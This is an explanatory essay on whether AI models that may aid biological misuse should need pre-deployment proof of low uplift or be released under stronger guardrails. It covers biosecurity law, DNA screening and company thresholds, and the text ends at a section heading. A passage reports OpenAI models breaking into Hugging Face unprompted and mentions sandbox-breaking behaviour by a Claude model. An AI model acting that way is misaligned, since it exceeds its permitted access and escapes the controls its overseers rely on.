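# Releasing AI models that may make dangerous biology easier: proof before deployment or stronger guardrails

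## The choice, and the biological risk behind it

Before a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, someone has to decide on what terms other people may use it. Biology makes that decision hard because a model that can explain to a student how a virus spreads may also help someone who wants to spread one. The developer may run every test it can think of on the finished model and still be unable to say with confidence whether it would help someone cause a biological disaster. The developer or a regulator then has to set a condition for release.

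One possible condition for release is a *pre-deployment demonstration*, which requires the developer to show beforehand that the model does not give a would-be attacker more than a stated amount of help. The alternative is to permit release under stronger *guardrails*, which are controls on a released model. Developers can train the model to refuse some requests, watch accounts for signs of misuse, check who their users are, and protect the model's *weights*, the trained numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. They can add a *classifier*, a separate system that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags content it classifies as dangerous. Under *managed access*, which companies often call trusted access, only vetted users get the sensitive capabilities. Much of the literature calls all these controls safeguards.

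*Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful biological task that comes from using the model, compared with a stated *baseline*. The baseline is whatever the person could have used anyway, such as the internet alone or the models already on sale. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 2 in 100 untrained people could finish some task with the internet, 5 in 100 with existing models, and 6 in 100 with the new one. The new model triples a person's chances compared with the internet alone, but adds one percentage point compared with existing models. A claim of "no uplift" therefore means little without a stated baseline.

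A *threshold* is the level of uplift or capability at which a developer or regulator requires further steps before release. The goal of a demonstration is a *rule-out*, a finding that the evidence is strong enough to exclude uplift above the threshold. A developer may also present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can rest on a rule-out, guardrails, or both.

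People who demand proof before deployment want to know whether the model is dangerous. A developer who relies on guardrails may concede that it is, but must show that the guardrails can contain the danger. Evidence on one point therefore does little to settle the other. A regulator can't use a trial with untrained volunteers to judge whether a classifier works, or use even an excellent classifier's results to judge what a thief could do with stolen weights.

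Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released one underlying model in two versions in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the terms of the release. Classifiers on the widely available version, Claude Fable 5.2, block most biology research tasks, and another model, Opus 5, answers instead. Organisations can apply for the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.2, through a verification programme for the life sciences. This arrangement makes sense even if nobody can show that the underlying model is harmless.

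A rule can also apply the two conditions in sequence. The developer first tries to show that the model's uplift is below the threshold. If this succeeds, the developer can release the model with ordinary controls. If it fails, either because the tests find uplift above the threshold or because they are too weak to rule it out, the developer must put stronger guardrails in place before release. This avoids a problem with requiring proof alone, which could keep a useful model off the market only because nobody had designed a good enough experiment.

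However, a developer who can always fall back on guardrails may not bother with expensive tests. That may be tolerable if the guardrails are good and turn away enough paying customers that a clean test result is still worth having. But the fallback mostly does not exist for an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that monitoring, revoking access and screening outputs all require the developer to control the deployment.

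### From intention to harm

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test a biological agent in a laboratory, and release it. She sees technical, operational and motivational barriers all along that pathway. Four broad stages are enough for setting conditions on a model's release: information, materials, laboratory work and release of the agent.

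Language models help most with information. They can find and combine scattered literature, explain it at whatever level the reader needs, and suggest a plan. They cannot supply materials, but they might help a person get past the controls on them. Guerra, in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), lists this risk separately from uplift and calls it "biosecurity circumvention". One control on materials is *synthesis screening*, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is.

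Opinion is divided on how much AI models help with laboratory work. The traditional reassurance is that such work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. In the studies they review, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on computer-based biology tasks, while a randomised trial with 153 participants found no significant gain in completing work in a *wet lab*, where people handle real biological material. On that reading, lack of practical skill remains a barrier even when a model supplies the knowledge.

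Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, think people rely too heavily on this. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. There is also some doubt about what the trial measured. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. If so, some of the participants' apparent lack of laboratory skill was due to errors by mid-2025 models, which newer models may not make.

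Release, the last stage, is physical too, and a model's contribution there is probably limited to planning.

A crude calculation shows why so much of the argument is about the laboratory stage. It multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get the chance of completing the whole path. With invented figures of 0.5 for information, 0.2 for materials, 0.05 for laboratory work and 0.5 for release, the result is 0.0025, or one in 400. A model that supplied perfect information would only double this, by raising the first figure to 1, while one that raised the laboratory figure from 0.05 to 0.2 would quadruple it. In reality, help at one stage also helps with the next, and nobody knows the true figures.

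No one can measure the product directly, either. Researchers cannot ask a volunteer to build a weapon, so they rely on what RAND's Guerra calls "snapshots" of parts of the path. These include written tests, trials on harmless stand-in tasks, and *red-teaming*, in which experts play attackers trying to get dangerous help from a model. A demonstration has to infer the whole from these partial results.

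### Chatbots, agents and design tools

The public mostly meets AI as a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Behind it is a *large language model*, a system trained on great quantities of text to produce more text. The same model becomes an *AI agent* when somebody connects it to software that lets it plan a task in steps, use other programs and act on what they return. (The word is awkward in this field, where a "biological agent" is a microbe, virus or toxin.)

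The software built around a model matters to the release decision because it can make the system more capable than the model alone. Chan and colleagues cite CRISPR-GPT, an agent system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. A demonstration on the chatbot alone may therefore not hold for an agent that a customer later builds on it. Agents acting entirely on their own are a more distant worry. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that any AI agent has independently begun a biological weapons project.

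A *biological design tool* is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Two others, Evo and Evo 2, work on genomes, and scientists have used them to design complete viruses that infect bacteria but not people. Chan and colleagues report that sixteen of the designs were viable in the laboratory. They also report that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish with experimental confirmation.

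Chatbots and biological design tools need different guardrails. A developer can train a chatbot to decline dangerous requests because their wording often reveals the user's purpose. A design tool takes in a sequence or structure and returns another. Its input doesn't show what the user intends, so it cannot refuse. Protection must come mostly from outside the model, through limits on who may use it and checks on what it produces and on who tries to turn the output into physical DNA.

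### Who stands to gain

Uplift also depends on who is using the model. Chan and colleagues suspect that people with some university biology may gain more than novices with no laboratory training, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. An organised group can pool its members' skills, so it can act on information more easily than a lone individual can. Insiders, who already work where dangerous materials are, pose a separate problem because they can get round the identity and authorisation checks that would stop an outsider.

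State programmes, at the far end, already have such a high baseline that a model adds little in proportion, although a modest improvement to a well-equipped programme could matter more in absolute terms than a large improvement to an amateur's abilities. Guerra says in the RAND interview that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but will not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state. The same seems true of requiring proof before deployment, because a state with its own laboratories and specialists does not depend on a company's decision to sell. The case for either condition therefore rests mainly on the risk from individuals and groups less capable than states.

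The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington research institute, judged states unlikely to mount large biological attacks in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, but found the record of lone wolves, terrorists and apocalyptic groups "unnerving". Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, holds that AI can amplify the expertise of an organisation that already has laboratories but does not remove the need for that expertise. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report on an analysis in The Guardian, adds that experts regard AI's help to such organisations as a more immediate risk than its help to novices.

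Recent experience fits her concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists in five cases where their use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that no law required the company to act. The five cases may not have been weapons programmes. Digi24 notes that legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for future pandemics, and a company can see a user's request much more clearly than the motive behind it.

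That difficulty arises because biology is *dual-use*, which means that the same knowledge and tools serve beneficial and harmful ends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict which changes in the virus might let it escape people's immunity, and this helped to speed up work on vaccines. An attacker could use the same predictions, so a model that fails a demonstration may well be the one that vaccine researchers most want, and a classifier strict enough to stop an attacker will also stop some of those researchers. Release conditions for AI models mostly concern *biosecurity*, the prevention of deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents. *Biosafety* concerns accidents in legitimate research, but a model that helps inexperienced people do risky experiments could plausibly cause more accidents too.

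### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Nobody has yet documented a biological attack that depended on AI. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, called the danger "not yet realised" but gave it more weight than any other misuse of AI. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports two separate worries: that comparatively unsophisticated people might gain capability if guardrails do not work as intended, and that AI might generate pathogens nobody has seen before. Later that month the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

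The developers speak in similar terms. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, told the Financial Times that anyone who wants improvements in health will "also see the possibility of these things being misused". The article, which ran in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stepping up biological testing and access controls after events in computer security alarmed them. Anthropic's Mythos model had caused a scare over its hacking abilities, and in July OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face without any person instructing them to. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops tests of AI capability, expects something comparable in biology within a year, though this is only one person's forecast.

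MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), from the magazine's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that there is no scientific consensus on the level of risk, but that scientists and policymakers are unprepared.

This disagreement is uncomfortable because the possible harm is so large. Guerra's team at RAND plans for events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed a confirmed 7 million people or so, and she points out that the naturally occurring influenza of 1918 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million. If a release raised the chance of a 70-million-death event by only one in 100,000, it would cause an expected 700 deaths, but a trial with a few hundred volunteers could not detect a change that small.

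There may also be no clear warning that a model has become dangerous in biology. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, said in the same Financial Times report that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect because testers can try it out on computers, whereas the equivalent check in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". A company with a finished model may have to choose its terms of release before any such experiment has produced results.

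## What existing biosecurity rules control

Most government biosecurity rules predate concerns about chatbots, but they still matter to a decision about releasing one, because an attacker with perfect instructions would still have to get past them. They also show how the two release conditions work in practice, since biologists already work under both. Some rules restrict who may hold a dangerous material, and others require scientists to justify an experiment before starting it.

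### Duties on states

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits its member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. The ban applies to agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than to a list of organisms. A state may therefore keep a pathogen for vaccine research but not for a weapons programme. The wording also covers agents that nobody had thought of in the 1970s, including any that an AI model might help to design.

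Enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention requires judging the purpose of a state's work, but the convention provides no inspectors to do this. The Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons programme after joining. Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action.

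The Biological Weapons Convention binds states and leaves each one to stop people on its territory from making weapons. Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every state, including those outside the convention, to outlaw the acquisition of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons by non-state groups and to control related materials. A Council committee collects governments' reports on what they have done, but it cannot punish those that have done little. The resolution counts some technology among the related materials, so a government could perhaps interpret this duty as covering an AI model, though the text doesn't require it to.

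### Permission to hold an agent

In the United States, the select agent rules directly restrict access to dangerous pathogens and toxins listed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture. A laboratory must register before it holds anything on the list, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. The two agencies inspect laboratories and must approve any transfer from one laboratory to another. Breaking the rules can be a crime.

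These rules don't cover anything not on the list, and they do little about an agent that someone finds in nature. They also cannot remove the risk from people who pass the checks. Congress tightened the system after somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, and the FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory.

Managed access to an AI model follows much the same plan: vet the person, limit what each person can reach, and keep records. The precedent suggests that scientists will accept vetting when the material is plainly dangerous and the list is short. It is less useful for predicting what happens after a theft. Even a tiny stolen sample of a pathogen matters because it can multiply, but the thief needs a laboratory and some skill to grow it. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only storage and computers, and an inventory check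 would not reveal the theft because the original stays in place. Regulators also have no equivalent list for AI models, because they have to measure what a model can do rather than name it as they would a bacterium.

### Justifying an experiment before it starts

Research oversight requires scientists to persuade someone that an experiment is acceptable before they do it. Much of the controversy concerns *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties and sometimes makes it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do this work to anticipate how viruses may evolve and to develop vaccines.

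American policy on high-risk biological research has been unstable. The government introduced its 2024 oversight policy and then quickly rescinded it, according to Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners judged the policy. In May 2025, an executive order suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work and called for a new policy. The U.S. Government issued that policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in July 2026.

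The new policy bars federal money for research on a biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. Other research that could lead to one of those outcomes may go ahead after review. The scientist declares in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it may, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. Before the government funds the work, they must write a plan to keep it out of the prohibited category. A single independent body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable. That body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its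 federal life sciences money for up to five years.

This is close to requiring proof before deployment, but the standard of proof is looser than the one some people want for AI. Research "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Reviewers judge this by reading a proposal, without requiring a trial. A rule that required AI developers to run controlled experiments to rule out uplift would be stricter than this policy is for people who work with the pathogens themselves.

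The policy is stricter in another respect. A laboratory that proposes prohibited research can get federal money only by changing the experiment so that it is no longer prohibited. Promising better safeguards is not enough. The policy therefore has no equivalent to releasing an AI model under stronger guardrails after it fails the test.

Requiring proof has also delayed research. In July 2026, nearly 15 months after the executive order, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) continued the hold on projects that the National Institutes of Health had flagged, until the new guidance and review body existed. A demand for evidence works as a ban if nobody can judge the evidence. Infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) object that the limits could weaken preparation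 for future outbreaks, and the American Society for Microbiology gives a similar warning in Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The policy allows a faster review of 30 days or less in declared emergencies and for work critical to national security.

The policy's penalty is the loss of federal money, so it has little power over anyone who doesn't take any. It only "strongly encourages" privately funded institutions to set up equivalent oversight, warning that failure to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal money. It also states that stopping all such research would require legislation. A large AI company doesn't depend on research grants, so a regulator would need some other penalty.

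Reviewers of an experiment also have an easier job than reviewers of a model. They look at one organism, one team and one purpose, and if something goes wrong, the scientist can stop the work and must report the problem within 24 hours. A general-purpose model has a vast number of uses, most of which nobody has proposed yet. Its developer can withdraw it from customers but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

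The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research leaves AI itself largely unregulated. Its prohibition does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or individual "of concern". The policy applies to federally funded research once a proposal includes plans to make the computer's design in the laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

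### When information counts as an export

Export controls come closer to covering what a language model produces, because they apply to information as well as goods. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two American regimes. The Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover items with both civilian and military uses, including proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department enforces the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover biological agents designed or modified for military purposes and technical data about them.

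Both regimes exempt information generally available to the public, so they do not cover much of the scientific literature that language models learn from. A company's confidential test results would not normally qualify for the exemption. The rules are less clear when a model combines public facts into something new. Bloomfield and colleagues think the result may count as controlled information even if every source was public.

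Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A tester in Washington who sends controlled results to a British colleague in California has legally exported them to Britain. This is a problem for anyone who wants proof before deployment, because many of the best biosecurity specialists are foreign nationals and red-teaming can produce the kind of information that the rules control.

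An export licence can take a month or more, while companies usually want to finish testing in weeks. A developer can delay the release, accept a worse evaluation by using only American testers, or risk heavy penalties by proceeding without a licence. The Commerce Department's rules are less restrictive because they require no licence for sending certain biological technologies to members of the Australia Group, 43 participants that coordinate their export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules have no comparable exemption for biological agents. Both departments can grant authorisations lasting several years, which would help a company that plans ahead.

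Another provision prohibits Americans anywhere in the world from knowingly helping to develop biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this should not cover testers who get a model to describe steps towards such a weapon, but they wrote in December 2025 that the Commerce Department had given no explicit guidance on the question.

Bloomfield and colleagues cite no company that the government has punished for safety testing, so the harm they describe comes mainly from caution and delay. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomfield and colleagues propose clearer guidance and a narrow exemption for approved testers. They would keep the export controls, partly because a released model's answers to foreign users may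 be illegal exports if they contain controlled information. This gives developers a reason to find out what their models can do before release.

Any law that requires a demonstration before deployment should settle this first. Otherwise, one part of the government would require thorough tests while another made it risky to employ the people best able to run them.

### Checking orders for DNA

Synthesis screening controls the ordering of custom DNA, a step in many biological projects. A scientist sends a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. The company can compare the order with known *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It can also check that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the material. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

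Companies began screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 showed the technology was dual-use, and that private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s. Federal guidance followed. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises the health department's version, which recommends checks on sequences, customers and later recipients. The advice also covers makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

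The US government first set a condition on buying synthetic nucleic acids in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that recipients of federal life sciences money had to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The May 2025 executive order called for the framework to be revised or replaced, and the White House issued the new policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. That was 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington.

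NTI describes the new policy as considerably tougher. Recipients of federal money may buy only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the individual letters of the genetic code. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes the earlier framework as screening in stretches of 200 nucleotides. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will verify the screening software and run mock attacks on it. Suppliers must verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions.

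Matching DNA orders against known pathogens works less well when a new sequence could do the same damage without resembling any of them. Regulators therefore want screening to consider what a sequence does. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out that a function-based standard was due to start on 13 October, and that eleven days beforehand suppliers still had no guidance on how to apply it. NSTM-6 has since made NIST responsible for maintaining both the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them.

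NSTM-6 takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal research money. Some suppliers may screen all customers anyway, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

A bill in Congress would close much of this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the equipment to make it, to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules on screening orders and customers, and would have to update them at least every two years. The department would also set up a way to detect dangerous sequences that a buyer has divided among several suppliers, without exposing customers' private information. Auditors would test suppliers at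 random intervals. Courts could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company.

To limit the burden on ordinary science, the bill would also let suppliers offer a faster review to universities with a good record, and the department would exempt plainly harmless products from customer checks.

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. A House bill on the same subject went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). On 12 November, NTI still treated both bills as pending and urged their sponsors to merge them so that a law could pass early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by early January 2027.

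Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread screening faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but the rules would not affect a company that has no interest in the American market.

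### Would it be enough to control the materials?

One could argue that governments should control materials and leave models alone, since an attacker eventually needs a physical agent. This argument has considerable merit. Screening orders works the same way whether the buyer used a guarded model, a stolen one, a downloaded one or a textbook. It is also much easier to test than uplift, because a tester can place a suspicious order and see whether the company accepts it. A good screening system places little burden on legitimate biologists, whereas a classifier on a model may block their work altogether.

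The crude calculation in the previous section illustrates how much screening could reduce the risk. With its invented figures, an attacker had a 0.2 chance of obtaining materials and a one in 400 chance of completing the whole path. If screening cut the 0.2 to 0.02, the overall chance would fall to one in 4,000. A model that then quadrupled the attacker's chance of success in the laboratory would raise the overall chance to one in 1,000, still less than half the original chance.

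AI companies also support screening. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from scientists, technologists and former officials, calls for a legal requirement, and Nextgov reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The requirement would cost AI companies little because DNA suppliers would pay for it, but NTI says that major American suppliers have also endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market.

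The calculation assumes a screening system that does not yet exist. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). Even if suppliers meet the first target, nearly one in five might not screen properly, and an attacker needs only one. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants suppliers' practices kept secret enough that a bad actor cannot easily tell which of them might let an order through.

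AI can also weaken screening itself. Bloomfield and colleagues mention research in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in screening that AI made possible, and helped to repair them. The repair is encouraging, but screening has to keep up with the models whose release it supposedly makes safe.

Some attackers also need no supplier. An insider may already work with the agent, and others may get it from nature or a colleague. In the same calculation, a person who already has the material is certain to pass that stage and has a one in 80 chance overall, which screening cannot change. If a model then quadruples that person's chance of laboratory success, the overall chance rises to one in 20. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists cheaper synthesis and automated laboratories among the developments that give new actors access to capabilities once limited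 to states. These two developments may increase the number of people who can make what they need themselves.

Screening is therefore a strong reason to worry less about some routes to harm, and governments should probably require it whatever they decide about AI. But it is a poor substitute for conditions on a model's release. A developer that counts on screening in a safety case relies on a control that other companies operate and that the developer cannot tighten if it fails. Also, a model that goes on sale at the end of 2026 will have been in use for most of a year before NSTM-6 takes full effect.

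## Setting the threshold and the default when tests are inconclusive

If a developer promises that its model "does not meaningfully help" anyone who wants to cause a biological disaster, two honest testers could run different experiments and reach opposite verdicts. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the few early studies tested for different risks and made different assumptions about which threats to guard against. These differences make it hard to predict the risks of later models from those studies.

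A testable promise has to specify the attacker, the outcome, the amount of uplift and the baseline. For example, it might compare two people with science degrees but no laboratory training, one who uses the new model for eight weeks and one who has only the internet and the AI models of 2023. The first must be at most 5 percentage points more likely than the second to complete a harmless stand-in task. These figures are invented, and changing any of them could turn a pass into a fail.

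### Who, what and how much

Novices and specialists gain different things from a model, so testing one group does not show how much the model helps the other. Novices are also far more numerous, so a small increase in each one's chance of success could lead to more total harm than a large increase for a few experts. These differences are a reason to set separate thresholds for people with little training and for skilled teams.

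Pannu and colleagues argue that developers should test models before deployment, starting with capabilities that could lead to pandemics in people, animals or plants. They write mainly about models trained on biological data, but the reasoning applies to chatbots too. A transmissible pathogen can keep spreading long after the attacker has lost control of it, whereas a toxin or a pathogen that doesn't spread harms only the people it reaches directly. Testers can't check a model for every accident or crime it might contribute to, so they have to prioritize. Testing for a narrow set of capabilities also interferes less with ordinary biology, nearly all of which carries minimal risk.

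Pannu and colleagues would test what a model can do rather than how it handles a list of named pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it misses anything new and can give false confidence. They still think lists are useful for controlling access to whole organisms, as in the US select agent rules.

Under this approach, a model could pass even if it helps with attacks that kill hundreds of people. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that traditional biosafety pays more attention to smaller, more common risks. Putting pandemics first still seems right for expensive tests, since one pandemic could do more harm than many smaller attacks, but it is a poor reason to skip a cheap test that would catch a smaller danger. Anthropic has made a similar choice in designing its guardrails. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist,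 as saying that it does not try to block every misuse that could kill people without causing a pandemic.

How much uplift the threshold should allow is harder to settle. Tripling a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 would add only 0.02 expected successes if 1,000 novices tried, whereas raising a skilled team's chance from 20% to 25% would add 50 per 1,000 attempts. A threshold in percentage points therefore tracks harm more closely than one in relative terms. Estimating expected deaths from either would also require knowing how many people would try, which nobody knows.

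Published thresholds mostly avoid the problem by using words such as "significantly". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that it is unclear whether the company's threshold for novices requires a model to enable 0.01% of them or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, the threshold could mean one success or 10,000.

### The moving baseline

Suppose a regulator compares each new model with the best one already on sale, and rejects any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 15%. If five models come out in turn and each raises that chance by 10% over the one before, all five pass. But together the increases compound to about 61%, so an attacker whose chance of success was 2% before the first model has a chance of about 3.2% with the fifth.

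Limiting how much each model can increase the risk over the previous one does not limit the total increase. If the regulator had compared every model with the starting point, the second model would have failed, because two 10% increases compound to 21%.

The moving baseline fairly describes what a single decision can achieve. Once the fourth model is on sale, keeping the fifth off the market denies an attacker only the last 10%, while vaccine researchers lose all the help that model would have given them. But this argument assumes that the earlier models will stay available in their present form. A developer can add guardrails to an old model or withdraw it, unless it is an open-weight model. And if several companies use one another's products as the baseline, each can justify its next release by pointing to the others' latest ones.

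A fixed baseline prevents this, but it becomes less useful over time. Once models are well past the threshold, every new one fails, and a regulator no longer learns anything specific about the newest model from the result. Testing against the baseline also becomes harder, because volunteers who have used chatbots for years may not perform like people who never had them. A regulator could reasonably use both, with a fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs stronger guardrails and a moving one to measure how much the latest release adds.

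### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish thresholds that cover biological and chemical weapons, and Google's also cover radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical level, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, has a Critical Capability Level and a lower Tracked Capability Level that Google added in April.

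| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, a known kind of weapon that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Developing and using a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
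| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or an AI system working without people | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process of making a biological one | None |
| Google Tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
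| Google Critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

CB-2 is the most specific of these. Anthropic estimates that the specialists it refers to number in the hundreds. But its standard is demanding, because the model must "functionally substitute" for such a person, and a model could save a well-funded team years of work without doing that. Google's critical level depends on the word "severe", which its framework doesn't quantify.

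The levels also have different consequences. At CB-1, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include guardrails and security against theft of the weights. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. At both of Google's levels, an internal body must accept the remaining risk before release. At the critical level, the developers must also give that body a safety case.

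The definition of a release affects when a full assessment is required. Google may skip the full assessment before giving a model to a small group of trusted testers if the internal body accepts the risk. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google treats its expanded access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as this kind of low-risk release.

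Each company uses a fixed baseline for at least one threshold, which should guard against the gradual increase in the five-model example. But they return to a moving baseline when they decide whether their guardrails are good enough. Google may accept a release partly because other public models are just as capable and less well protected. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. Anthropic may also argue from "marginal risk", the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. When that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report containing it. These provisions make sense for a company assessing its own effect on the world, but if all three companies rely on them, total risk can rise while each correctly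 reports that it added little.

### Below, above or cannot tell

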